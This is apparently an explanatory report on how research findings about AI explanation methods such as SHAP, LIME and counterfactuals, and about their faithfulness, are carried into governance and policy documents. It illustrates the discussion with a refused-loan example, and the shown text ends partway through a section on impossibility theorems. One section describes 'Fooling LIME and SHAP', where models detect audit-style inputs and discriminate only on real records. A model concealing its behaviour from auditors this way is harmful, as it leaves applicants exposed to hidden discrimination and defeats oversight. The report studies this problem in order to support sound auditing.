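# How claims about AI interpretability travel from technical papers into governance and policy documents

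## Explanation methods, faithfulness and the documents that rely on them

AI interpretability, also called explainable AI, is the field that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why an AI system produces its outputs. This is difficult because a modern AI system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Training produces a set of numbers, sometimes billions of them, that nobody can read as they would written rules.

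Lenders, hospitals, courts and benefit offices still use such systems, and the people affected want reasons for the decisions. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies have asked for explanations in laws, guidance and technical standards, often based on technical research. Some of what they took from the research is accurate, but some goes further than anything the researchers showed or leaves out the conditions under which it held. Telling these apart requires some specific terms, most of which can be illustrated with a single refused loan.

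### One refused loan

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her current account and is refused a loan by a bank's automated system. They ask what she can do with the bank's explanation for the refusal. At least five quite different things could count as that explanation.

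The bank could send her a list of weighted factors. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives one for a similar refusal: credit score of 580, −0.35; annual income of $28,000, −0.25; existing debt of $10,000, −0.15; length of employment, +0.10. The factors with negative weights counted against the applicant. Methods that assign each input a number for its contribution to an output are called *feature attribution* methods, and the two that matter most for policy are SHAP and LIME. SHAP bases its numbers on Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. LIME generates many slightly altered versions of the application, records how the bank's model scores each one, and fits a simple model to those scores. The simple model's weights are the explanation. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), fitting whatever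 model predicts best and then explaining it with SHAP or LIME has become close to a default in credit risk management.

The bank could also tell her what would have changed the decision. In the example from Günther and colleagues, it advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of the smallest change to the input that would have produced the other outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the method, using the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The attraction, as the title suggests, is that the bank can state facts about the applicant on which the decision depended without describing the inside of its model. There are usually several such explanations for one refusal, and somebody has to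 choose which to send.

A bank could also avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. Suppose its whole rule were "refuse anyone with less than $14,000 in the account, unless they earn over $80,000". The applicant could see the $14,000 threshold for herself, and she would also learn that a salary over $80,000 would have been enough. A model simple enough to serve as its own explanation is an *inherently interpretable model*. SHAP lists and counterfactuals are *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate procedure produces after training for a model that people cannot read directly. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that size matters too, because a deep enough decision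 tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

A fourth candidate is a trace of the model's internal computation. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, and researchers have already applied it to lending. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma, an open language model from Google, as it handled mortgage applications. The study used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate components, to search four layers for components that varied with the applicant's race when credit score, income and loan size were held constant. An auditor might want such a trace very much, but an applicant could do little with it.

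Finally, some explanations are written in prose. A language model that makes a decision can write out its reasoning before it answers, called its *chain of thought*, or produce a justification afterwards on request. A bank with an ordinary scoring model can also give the SHAP numbers to a language model and have it draft the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes one such letter, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated for an applicant in a German credit dataset. The letter puts the likelihood of credit risk at 70%, against a threshold of 25% for approval, identifies the length of the loan as the strongest driver, and suggests asking for a term closer to 18 months. The language model that wrote the letter took no part in the decision, although the letter reads just like a decision-maker's account of its own reasons.

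*Explanation method* is the umbrella term for any technique behind these five answers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank's file also records that the applicant is divorced, and the model refuses her application for that reason. (US law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status.) The bank's letter falsely blames her low balance. The model would still refuse her if her balance were $14,000 instead of $4,000, but would approve her if the file said "married" instead of "divorced". The letter is still convincing, because she knows her balance is low and a loan officer would expect it to matter.

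An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out these definitions for language technology in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and they thought it dangerous that many researchers confused the two. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge will act on it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) make the same point about lending in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Without faithfulness, a lender could disclose an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

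An explanation can also be faithful without making sense to the person who receives it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for the rules on credit refusals, requires lenders to give the actual reason even then. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender whose scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of their car must give "age of automobile" as the reason, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

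Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge whether explanations are faithful, because anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they would make better decisions with the tool than without it. But the highlights would not show how the model reached its answer. So an explanation is not shown to be faithful by users approving of it or working better with it.

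What researchers can do is alter the input and watch the output. Write $s(x)$ for the strength of the model's support for refusing application $x$, and $R$ for the factors that the explanation cites. One test, *comprehensiveness*, takes the cited factors away:

$$s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

A large drop is a good sign, because the model evidently depended on those factors. Another, *sufficiency*, keeps only the cited factors:

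$$s(x) - s(x \text{ with only } R)$$

For sufficiency, a small drop is a good sign. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both seem like reasonable readings of "faithful", but Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might refuse any applicant who has a low balance or is new to their job. If an applicant meets both conditions, an explanation that cites only the balance scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the low balance alone is enough for a refusal, but scores zero on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant if the balance were repaired. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a real but incompletely specified requirement, and that whoever applies it has to decide which claim the explanation is supposed to express.

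Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will nearly always find inputs on which a given method fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems right, and it means that neither a single counterexample nor a single success is strong evidence for or against a policy that relies on the method.

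Putting explanations into prose makes all of this harder. The argument for turning vectors of signed numbers into letters is that applicants and loan officers do not read the numbers. But *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* says an ungrounded letter is "more persuasive than the correct one, not less". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes a similar bias in language models' explanations of their own answers to the way developers train them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gives the German credit letter a faithfulness score of 100% on the values, signs and ranking of the factors, but this score measures only agreement with the SHAP numbers. If those numbers misrepresent the model, the letter would repeat the error and still get a perfect score.

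People who use explanation methods often do not check whether the explanations are faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of these methods. Of these, 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% said a main difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small and probably over-represents enthusiasts.

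An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets over the $100,000 limit and a home of its own, each of which bars admission. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high. The family reduces its assets, reapplies, and is refused again because of the home. The woman with $4,000 in her account runs a related risk. She might plan to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34 with $14,000, but Günther and colleagues point out that the bank's advice covers one exact change with everything else held fixed. With some models, being two years older or earning slightly more would mean that $14,000 was no longer enough, and she has no way of knowing whether the bank uses such a model.

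### Two words without an agreed meaning

Policy documents mostly use the words "interpretability" and "explainability", neither of which has a settled definition. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning", and that researchers used it both for models whose workings people can follow and for after-the-fact accounts of models whose workings they cannot. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors still distinguish the two words while others use them interchangeably, as Jacovi and Goldberg do. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, define explainability as the ability to communicate how a complex system works, and interpretability as a person's ability to understand it directly. They report no consensus among the people who write AI standards.

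Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) also found no shared definition when they interviewed 15 practitioners and academics for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on the subject from three leading conferences, of which it labelled only 11% as formally defining the goal. Members of a House of Lords inquiry into AI met the same problem early on, noting that "the terminology used by our witnesses varied widely" (quoted in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, 2024).

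Narrower terms are not much clearer. "Mechanistic" partly signals membership of a research community, as *Mechanistic?* (2024) argues. "Feature" can mean either an input, such as income, or a concept that researchers have located inside a network.

If a rule requires a system to be "interpretable", a bank could offer a three-line decision tree, a SHAP chart or a fluent paragraph, and claim compliance with any of them. From here on, this report therefore uses "interpretability" and "explainability" only for the field as a whole or when repeating a document's own wording, and otherwise uses the specific names above. "Feature" alone means an input, and "internal feature" means something inside the network. "Faithfulness" also covers what other writers call fidelity, descriptive accuracy or, in some policy documents, explanation accuracy. Official definitions also conflict with one another, and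 those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are discussed separately later.

### What force the documents have

Nannini and colleagues sorted European, US and British policy documents into communications, reports, regulations and standards. A somewhat finer division helps in judging what effects a mistaken sentence can have.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | What follows if a firm ignores it |
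|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | Researchers | Nothing; it carries only the weight of its evidence |
| Standards body report | Staff or committees of bodies such as NIST, which is not a regulator | Nothing directly, though laws and contracts can adopt a standard |
| Voluntary risk framework | Usually a government agency or standards body | No penalty, though customers and auditors may expect firms to follow it |
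| Supervisory guidance | Regulators of banks, insurers and similar firms | No breach of law in itself, but examiners may ask the firm to justify itself |
| Binding law | Legislatures, and agencies acting under a statute | Fines, orders or lawsuits |
| Parliamentary evidence | Companies, experts and campaigners, for a committee | Nothing, though the committee may repeat it in its recommendations |
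| Company safety report | The developer of the AI system | Mostly damage to its reputation, unless a law or contract makes the commitments binding |

US credit law has several of these layers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and Regulation B fills in the details. The CFPB's official interpretation adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness, though the CFPB does not prescribe a single method for selecting reasons. According to the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender may not simply check the closest reason on the sample form if it was not the factor used. The official interpretations also have legal weight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), section 706(e) of the Act protects lenders who follow them in good faith.

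In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular that clarified that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew its circulars on the subject in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the statutory duty and the official interpretation did not change. A lender that had read only about the withdrawal might have wrongly concluded that the duty no longer applied.

Papers and testimony to parliamentary committees have no legal force, but they can influence the law because a legislator can copy a sentence from either into a bill.

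### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each claim that travels from research into policy:

1. What did the original researchers show, on which models and data, and with what stated limits?
2. What did the writers of the policy document claim?
3. What did people find when they tested the method's faithfulness?
4. What depends on the difference?

*Drift* is a gap between the answers to questions 1 and 2. It can run in either direction, since an official may understate a finding or overstate it. The third question needs separate treatment because a regulator can report a paper word for word and still pass on a claim that later tests undermine, or exaggerate a claim that later tests support.

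The harm done by an overstated claim depends on how people use it. A remark that overrates SHAP in a committee hearing may do no harm. But if a lender relies on the same remark when deciding how to write its refusal letters, an applicant may respond to her letter by spending two years saving $10,000 that won't change the model's decision.

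## How research findings change on the way into policy documents

A finding about an explanation method usually passes through several documents before it affects the letter a bank sends when it refuses a loan. Researchers publish a paper, and someone summarises it alongside dozens of others in a survey or expert report. Officials turn the summary into a principle or guidance, legislators or a standards committee write a rule, and firms work out how to comply. Many claims skip a step or two. The people at each step want different things from what they read, which probably accounts for much of what gets lost.

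Researchers write for other researchers and have to persuade reviewers that a result is new and the evidence sound, so they report which models and datasets they tested and usually add a section on limitations. A survey has room for only a sentence or two on each paper, and the limitations are the obvious thing to cut.

Officials who write principles or guidance need statements that apply to many systems and tell people what to do. An appraisal of public policy and mental health is titled *We're not short of people telling us what the problems are. We're short of people telling us what to do*. In *How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute a similar idea to Nathan Caplan, who saw scientists and policymakers as two communities, the first looking for understanding and the second for knowledge they can apply. A paper that finds SHAP faithful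 on some models and unfaithful on others is hard to turn into an instruction.

Legislators and standards committees need wording that their members will accept and that a court or an auditor can apply. Vague wording is easier to agree on but harder to apply. In Europe, standards contain much of the technical detail. As Nannini and colleagues explain, a firm that follows a recognised standard can gain a "presumption of conformity" with the law behind it, so a committee's phrasing may matter as much to the firm as the legislature's. Compliance staff, who receive the claim last, need a procedure they can carry out and a record they can show an auditor, so they have little reason to go back to the original paper.

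Britain went through several of these steps. The government's AI Sector Deal, an industrial plan, announced a collaboration between the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute. In 2020 the two published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which has separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and managers. Workbooks and workshops helped organisations apply it. Nannini and colleagues call it the first comprehensive government report on the technical side of explainability, but when they wrote in early 2023, Britain had not turned it into a binding standard or regulation.

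Governments also influence the research. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced funding for what Nannini and colleagues describe as the first research programme in "Explainable AI". A call for funding applications describes what an agency hopes researchers will achieve, but a later reader can easily mistake this for what researchers can already do.

### How often policy documents cite research

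Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed about 17.5 million documents in Overton, a database of policy documents from around the world. Overton had detected scholarly references in only 7.7% of them. The share was 31.0% for think tanks and 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations, but 4.7% for governments, which supplied 85.7% of the documents. Law had the lowest share of the six broad topic groups they compared. Documents about law and politics cite other policy documents more often than research, so the texts with the most legal force may well be among those that cite the fewest papers.

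The 7.7% figure doesn't measure how much policy rests on research. Overton includes almost anything that a policy-focused organisation publishes by or for policymakers, and nobody would expect footnotes in much of it. Murat and colleagues point out that officials may also read research without citing it. Overton also misses some references, partly because it looks for DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers register for papers. It does worse on documents in Japanese or Chinese, and on references to work without a DOI.

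That last gap may matter for AI because machine learning researchers publish much of their work as preprints and conference papers, many of which have no DOI in the register that Overton searches. In *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024) used Overton to study AI policy documents, whose number has grown substantially since 2018. The research cited in these documents came predominantly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and the United States was the central hub for producing and funding it. Officials may favour those journals, but some of the pattern could come from what Overton can detect. Much of the research on faithfulness has appeared at conferences rather than in journals.

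AI policy documents that connect to research articles usually do so through another policy document. Cao and colleagues examined 9,963 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million citation links to research articles. About 6% of the links were direct. In the other 94%, the document cited a second policy document, which had cited the article. Intergovernmental organisations often published the intermediate document. An indirect link doesn't prove that the first document drew on the article's finding, because it may cite the second document for something else. If it did draw on the finding, its writers may have seen only the second document's summary.

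*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) covers 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations. Large bodies such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the World Health Organization tended to cite a paper first, and smaller organisations followed. If the smaller organisations copy the larger ones' wording as well as the reference, an early misreading could spread, but the study did not track wording.

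The same study found that a few scientists account for much of the research that reaches these organisations. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the scientists with policy citations produced 30% of the cited work. Over 40% of the top 100 had served as authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so the people who did the research often help to summarise it. In data science and AI, 3.5% of such scientists produced the same share, and the leading ones did not form a connected group. This difference doesn't prove anything about accuracy, but it may leave AI researchers with fewer chances to see a summary of their work and object to it.

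Tracing a claim is slow when policy documents give so few references. Suppose a guidance document states that "techniques exist to explain complex models" and gives no source. The writer may have relied on the paper that introduced LIME, a vendor's brochure or a conversation. A reader can compare the sentence with what researchers had shown by the time the guidance was published, but similar wording can only suggest a source.

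### What happens to a claim as people cite it

The most detailed study of how citation can distort a claim comes from medicine. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the belief that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce and are injured by β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. He searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for every English-language paper that addressed the belief, extracted the relevant statements, and recorded which papers each statement cited. This gave him a network of 242 papers and 675 citations.

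Four papers with data supporting the belief, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to the main experimental evidence. Six papers with data that weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%, although nobody had refuted them. Greenberg called this neglect *citation bias*.

Review articles then multiplied the support without adding evidence, which he called *amplification*. Papers form a chain when A cites B and B cites C. By 2007, the network contained 220,553 supportive chains and 28 critical ones. Four reviews by one research group appeared in 95% of all chains.

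Some claims changed when later papers cited them. One paper suggested that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations supporting claims about this timing, nine were to papers that did not address it. Another study found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive citation chains.

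Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals under the US Freedom of Information Act and found biased citation or invented facts in eight of them. He did not test whether the belief was true, and because he studied only one belief, his results are weak evidence of how common such distortion is.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A "quotation" here is any claim that a writer attributes to a source, whether or not in the original words. An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the source did not support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of all quotations. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. It varies widely between studies, and the paper's model implies that a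 new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

These problems also occur outside medicine. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applied a similar network method to claims about food in 764 documents and claims about water in 2,926, and reached the conclusion in its title.

There is less evidence from policy documents themselves. Most of the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled examined research articles, although one covered mental health policy. *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)* (Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues, 2026) checked all 154 citations to peer-reviewed empirical studies in a US government report on children's health. It rated 48.7% as accurate, 31.2% as partially accurate and 20.1% as inaccurate. An earlier study cited in the paper rated 81.2% of citations in major psychology journals as accurate. But the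 health report was already notorious for citing studies that did not exist, so it is a poor guide to the typical government document.

Applying any of this to AI policy is an inference. The case for it is that the mechanisms depend on ordinary writing habits that officials and their advisers presumably share: citing summaries, repeating what others have repeated, and finding a positive result easier to use than a failed test. But policy documents contain far fewer citations, serve different purposes, and often go through public consultations in which researchers can object. It seems reasonable to expect the same kinds of error in AI policy, though there is no good reason to expect them at the same rates.

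### Studies of policy on explainability

Nannini and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK with research on explanation methods and on how people use them. They collected documents from 2018 onwards from official websites, chose them by relevance and availability, and used the latest version of each. Their list, which they describe as non-exhaustive, has 32 communications, reports and regulations, plus a separate set of standards. They coded the documents for common themes, including related ideas such as transparency and trustworthiness, but left out passages where "explanation" meant one person justifying a business decision to another.

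They found three main gaps:

- **Definition.** Documents often called for explainability without specifying who needed the explanation, for what purpose, or what kind would do. Even "end-user" was ambiguous, since it could mean the loan officer who operates a system or the applicant who receives the explanation.
- **Feasibility.** Documents tended to treat explainability as something developers could simply add. The methods that existed worked only for particular kinds of data, task and model, and researchers had found many of them unfaithful, inconsistent or easy to manipulate.
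- **Usability.** Developers may not know which methods exist or how to apply them, and recipients may misread an explanation or trust it too readily. The documents paid little attention to either problem.

They were also concerned that the rules let providers choose whichever explanation was easiest to produce or made them look best. They recommended that policymakers define their terms and the intended audience, and write rules flexible enough to keep up with research but specific enough to enforce. They asked researchers to work on the kinds of explanation that policy calls for, and warned that language models might give explanations that were not factual.

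The study is a qualitative reading of policy documents, several of which were drafts, including the EU's AI Act, which has since become law. The study compares these documents with the general state of research, so it can show that a document does not address a known problem, but not whether a particular sentence misreports a particular paper.

*A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (Sloane and Wüllhorst, 2025) codes 129 enacted and proposed regulations from Europe, the US and Canada, 90% of them American. It identifies six ways of requiring transparency: human involvement in decisions, assessments, audits, disclosures, inventories and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). It does not code how the regulations use research.

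Researchers can code how policy documents use the research they cite, as *Does citation matter?* did for 86 Australian documents on obesity policy. Measuring drift in claims about faithfulness would require doing the same for a representative set of AI policy documents and checking each claim against its source. The cases in the following sections were chosen rather than sampled, so they can show how particular claims changed but not how often claims change.

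### Five kinds of drift

Suppose researchers test SHAP on two credit-scoring models whose inputs are unrelated to one another. They call an explanation faithful if the factor SHAP ranks first is also the one whose removal changes the score most, and they find that this is true for 80% of refusals. They add that they hope to adapt the method to language models. Later documents could misreport this study in at least five ways.

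| Kind of drift | What a later document says | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lost caveat | "On two credit models, SHAP found the most important factor in 80% of refusals." | It omits that the inputs were unrelated, which an applicant's income and debts usually are not. |
| Aim reported as an ability | "Researchers can now use the method to explain language models." | They only hoped to. |
| Changed definition | "SHAP gave faithful explanations, meaning ones that applicants found convincing, in 80% of refusals." | The test measured changes in the score, and no applicant saw an explanation. |
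| Widened scope | "SHAP finds the main reason for 80% of AI decisions." | The researchers tested two credit models. |
| Missing or second-hand source | "Research shows that SHAP is reliable," with no reference, or with a reference to a consultant's report. | A reader cannot get from the sentence to the test. |

One sentence can contain several of these faults. Every summary leaves something out, so an omission counts as a lost caveat only if the missing detail would change what a careful reader concluded. A missing source is different because the claim may still be accurate, but without the source the other four faults are harder to detect.

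The health report that Marcus and colleagues checked contains real examples of two of these changes. It cited a study of the Romanian meat industry to argue for reducing American food safety regulation, without mentioning Romania. It also stated that ear tubes had not reduced children's ear infections in trials, but omitted that the comparison group had received antibiotics, which the same report criticised as over-prescribed. Greenberg's example of early amyloid deposits resembles an aim reported as an ability, since in both cases later writers present a researcher's guess or hope as fact.

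Selective citation can mislead even when each claim is reported accurately. A document could repeat the findings of five favourable studies of SHAP word for word and omit five that found it unfaithful.

The health report also understated a finding. It stated that removing the tonsils and adenoids of children with sleep apnoea "conferred no benefit in trials", but the study it cited found improvements in symptoms, behaviour and overall health. An AI policy document would make the same mistake if it cited one method's failure on one kind of model as proof that nobody can explain any complex model. A legislator who believed this might drop a requirement that lenders could have met.

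## What feature attribution computes and how faithful it has proved

SHAP and LIME both return a number for each input. These numbers measure something narrower than how much each input mattered to the decision, but they look like measurements of that, and a policy document can easily describe them as such. Most of the known failures come from interpreting the numbers too broadly.

### How LIME builds an explanation

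A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near any one input. LIME relies on this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which for a refused loan application goes roughly as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, changing some inputs at random and leaving the rest. (With text, LIME deletes words. With photographs, it greys out patches.)
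2. Run the bank's model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks the further it is from the original.
4. Pick a small number of inputs that account well for the scores, and fit a linear model to them. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The fitting step looks for the simple model $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

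Here $x$ is the original application, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ records which parts of the original the copy kept. The bank's model gives the copy a score of $f(z)$, the simple model predicts $g(z')$, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight, based on how close it is to the original.

The explanation can depend heavily on how fast the weight falls with distance, which someone has to choose. Under the earlier rule, a bank refuses anyone with less than $14,000 in the account unless they earn over $80,000. The applicant has $4,000 and earns $50,000. If nearly all the weight goes to copies with balances between $2,000 and $6,000 and similar incomes, all of which the model refuses, the fitted line is flat and LIME gives her balance a weight of zero. If copies with $20,000 also count, her balance becomes the leading factor. Both explanations correctly describe the copies they were fitted to,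 but only the second would help her see that a larger balance could get her approved.

Because the copies are random, two runs on the same application can also produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed early on that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty, which a list of weights alone does not reveal.

LIME can still find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic, so its explanation showed that the 94% figure could not be trusted. The word came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the "Atheism" class.

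The abstract of the LIME paper says that the method explains any classifier's predictions "in an interpretable and faithful manner". Later in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no simple model may explain the prediction faithfully. They suggest measuring how closely the simple model matches the classifier on altered copies of the input and showing the user the result. A policy adviser who read only the abstract would miss both the warning and the suggested check.

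### How SHAP divides the credit

To divide a joint payoff, the Shapley rule behind SHAP brings the players in one at a time, notes how much the payoff changes as each arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The share of input $i$ is

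$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

- $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $|F|$ is how many there are.
- $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one.
- $v(S)$ is the payoff for group $S$. In SHAP, this is the average output one would expect from the model knowing only the inputs in $S$.
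- The square bracket is the change that $i$ makes when it joins the group.
- The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. (The exclamation mark means a factorial: $3! = 3\times2\times1$.)

The model that refuses anyone with a low balance or a new job is a simple example. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. If half of all applicants have a low balance, half are new to their job, and the two are unrelated, the model refuses three-quarters of applicants, so the payoff is 3/4 when neither feature is known. For an applicant with both problems, knowing either or both makes refusal certain, so the payoff is 1. Her balance therefore adds 1/4 if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known second, which averages to 1/8. Her new job also gets 1/8.

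The two shares add up to 1/4, the difference between her refusal probability of 1 and the average refusal rate. Reading either share as a percentage of the decision is a mistake that comes up again in guidance for banks and insurers.

### Filling in the absent features

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP needs substitute values for the inputs outside $S$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the inputs in $S$. In practice, software fills in the missing values from other people's records, runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs.

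The definition calls for borrowing values that are realistic given what is already known. If the applicant's income is low, the values should come from other people with low incomes. A common shortcut is to treat the inputs as unrelated and borrow values from anyone.

Suppose a model refuses applicants with low incomes and ignores everything else. Half of all applicants have low incomes and live in one district, and the other half have high incomes and live in another. For a refused applicant, borrowing missing values only from people who match the known ones gives income 1/4 and district 1/4, because the district reveals the income. The shortcut of borrowing from all applicants gives income 1/2 and district 0. People call both results SHAP values, but an auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood would draw opposite conclusions from them. The shortcut correctly shows that the model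 ignores the district, but it does so by feeding the model applicants who do not exist, such as low earners in the high earners' district.

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because 30 inputs already form more than a billion groups. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the shares by fitting a weighted linear model to a sample of groups, much as LIME does. Its weights come from the Shapley formula, whereas LIME's are a rule of thumb.

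### What the axioms guarantee

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only shares with three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The shares and the average output add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness.** An input that is absent from the case gets no credit.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its share does not fall.

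This theorem explains much of SHAP's reputation, but it applies only once somebody has chosen $v$. The two ways of borrowing give different functions $v$, and the theorem guarantees a unique answer for each.

"Local accuracy", which also sounds like faithfulness, constrains only the total of the attributions. In the balance-or-job example, giving the balance the whole 1/4 and the new job nothing would satisfy it. The axioms determine how to divide the credit, but they do not establish that this particular decision depends on an input with a large share. Lundberg and Lee also report user studies in which SHAP matched human intuition better than rival methods did, which is evidence of plausibility.

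### Tests from 2018 to 2022

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), tested attribution methods for images. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classification. The researchers replaced what a trained network had learned with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. A map that reflects the network's learning should change drastically. Maps based on plain gradients (how fast the output changes as each pixel changes) changed drastically. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation barely changed, so they could look convincing even after the network had lost everything it had learned.

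This kind of test can rule out a method, but a method that passes may still be unfaithful. Plain gradients passed, yet in later experiments, described below, they did about as badly as guessing on image models.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer could hide a model's discrimination from both methods. LIME and SHAP query the model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real person's record. The researchers built models that detected such inputs and discriminated only when the record looked real, so the explanations described how the models behaved on artificial records. The technique worked against both methods, though more completely against LIME. An auditor therefore cannot rely on either method to expose a dishonest developer. This doesn't show that ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations are wrong, since an honest developer would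 not build such a model.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tabular, text and image data. The methods often disagreed about which features were most important, and sometimes about whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. Interviews with data scientists suggested that most had met such conflicts at work. They had no principled way to resolve them and tended to rely on a favourite method or a rule of thumb. When methods disagree, a lender could also choose whichever explanation suited it. Bordt and colleagues examined this danger in 2022, and it is relevant to the legal rules discussed later.

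### When attribution does no better than guessing

People often use SHAP to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, in a study of cancer drug trials, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this study and proves that such inferences are unreliable in general.

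Suppose a user sees only the attribution for an applicant's balance and has to say whether raising it a little would raise or lower her score. There are two success rates to consider: how often the user says "raise" when that is right, and how often the user says "lower" when that is right. Tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%. Always answering "raise" gives 100% and 0%. Any form of guessing that ignores the model gives two rates that add up to 100%. The theorem states that no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total. It holds under these conditions:

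- The attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the comparison data. In addition, if the model simply sums a separate effect for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both qualify.
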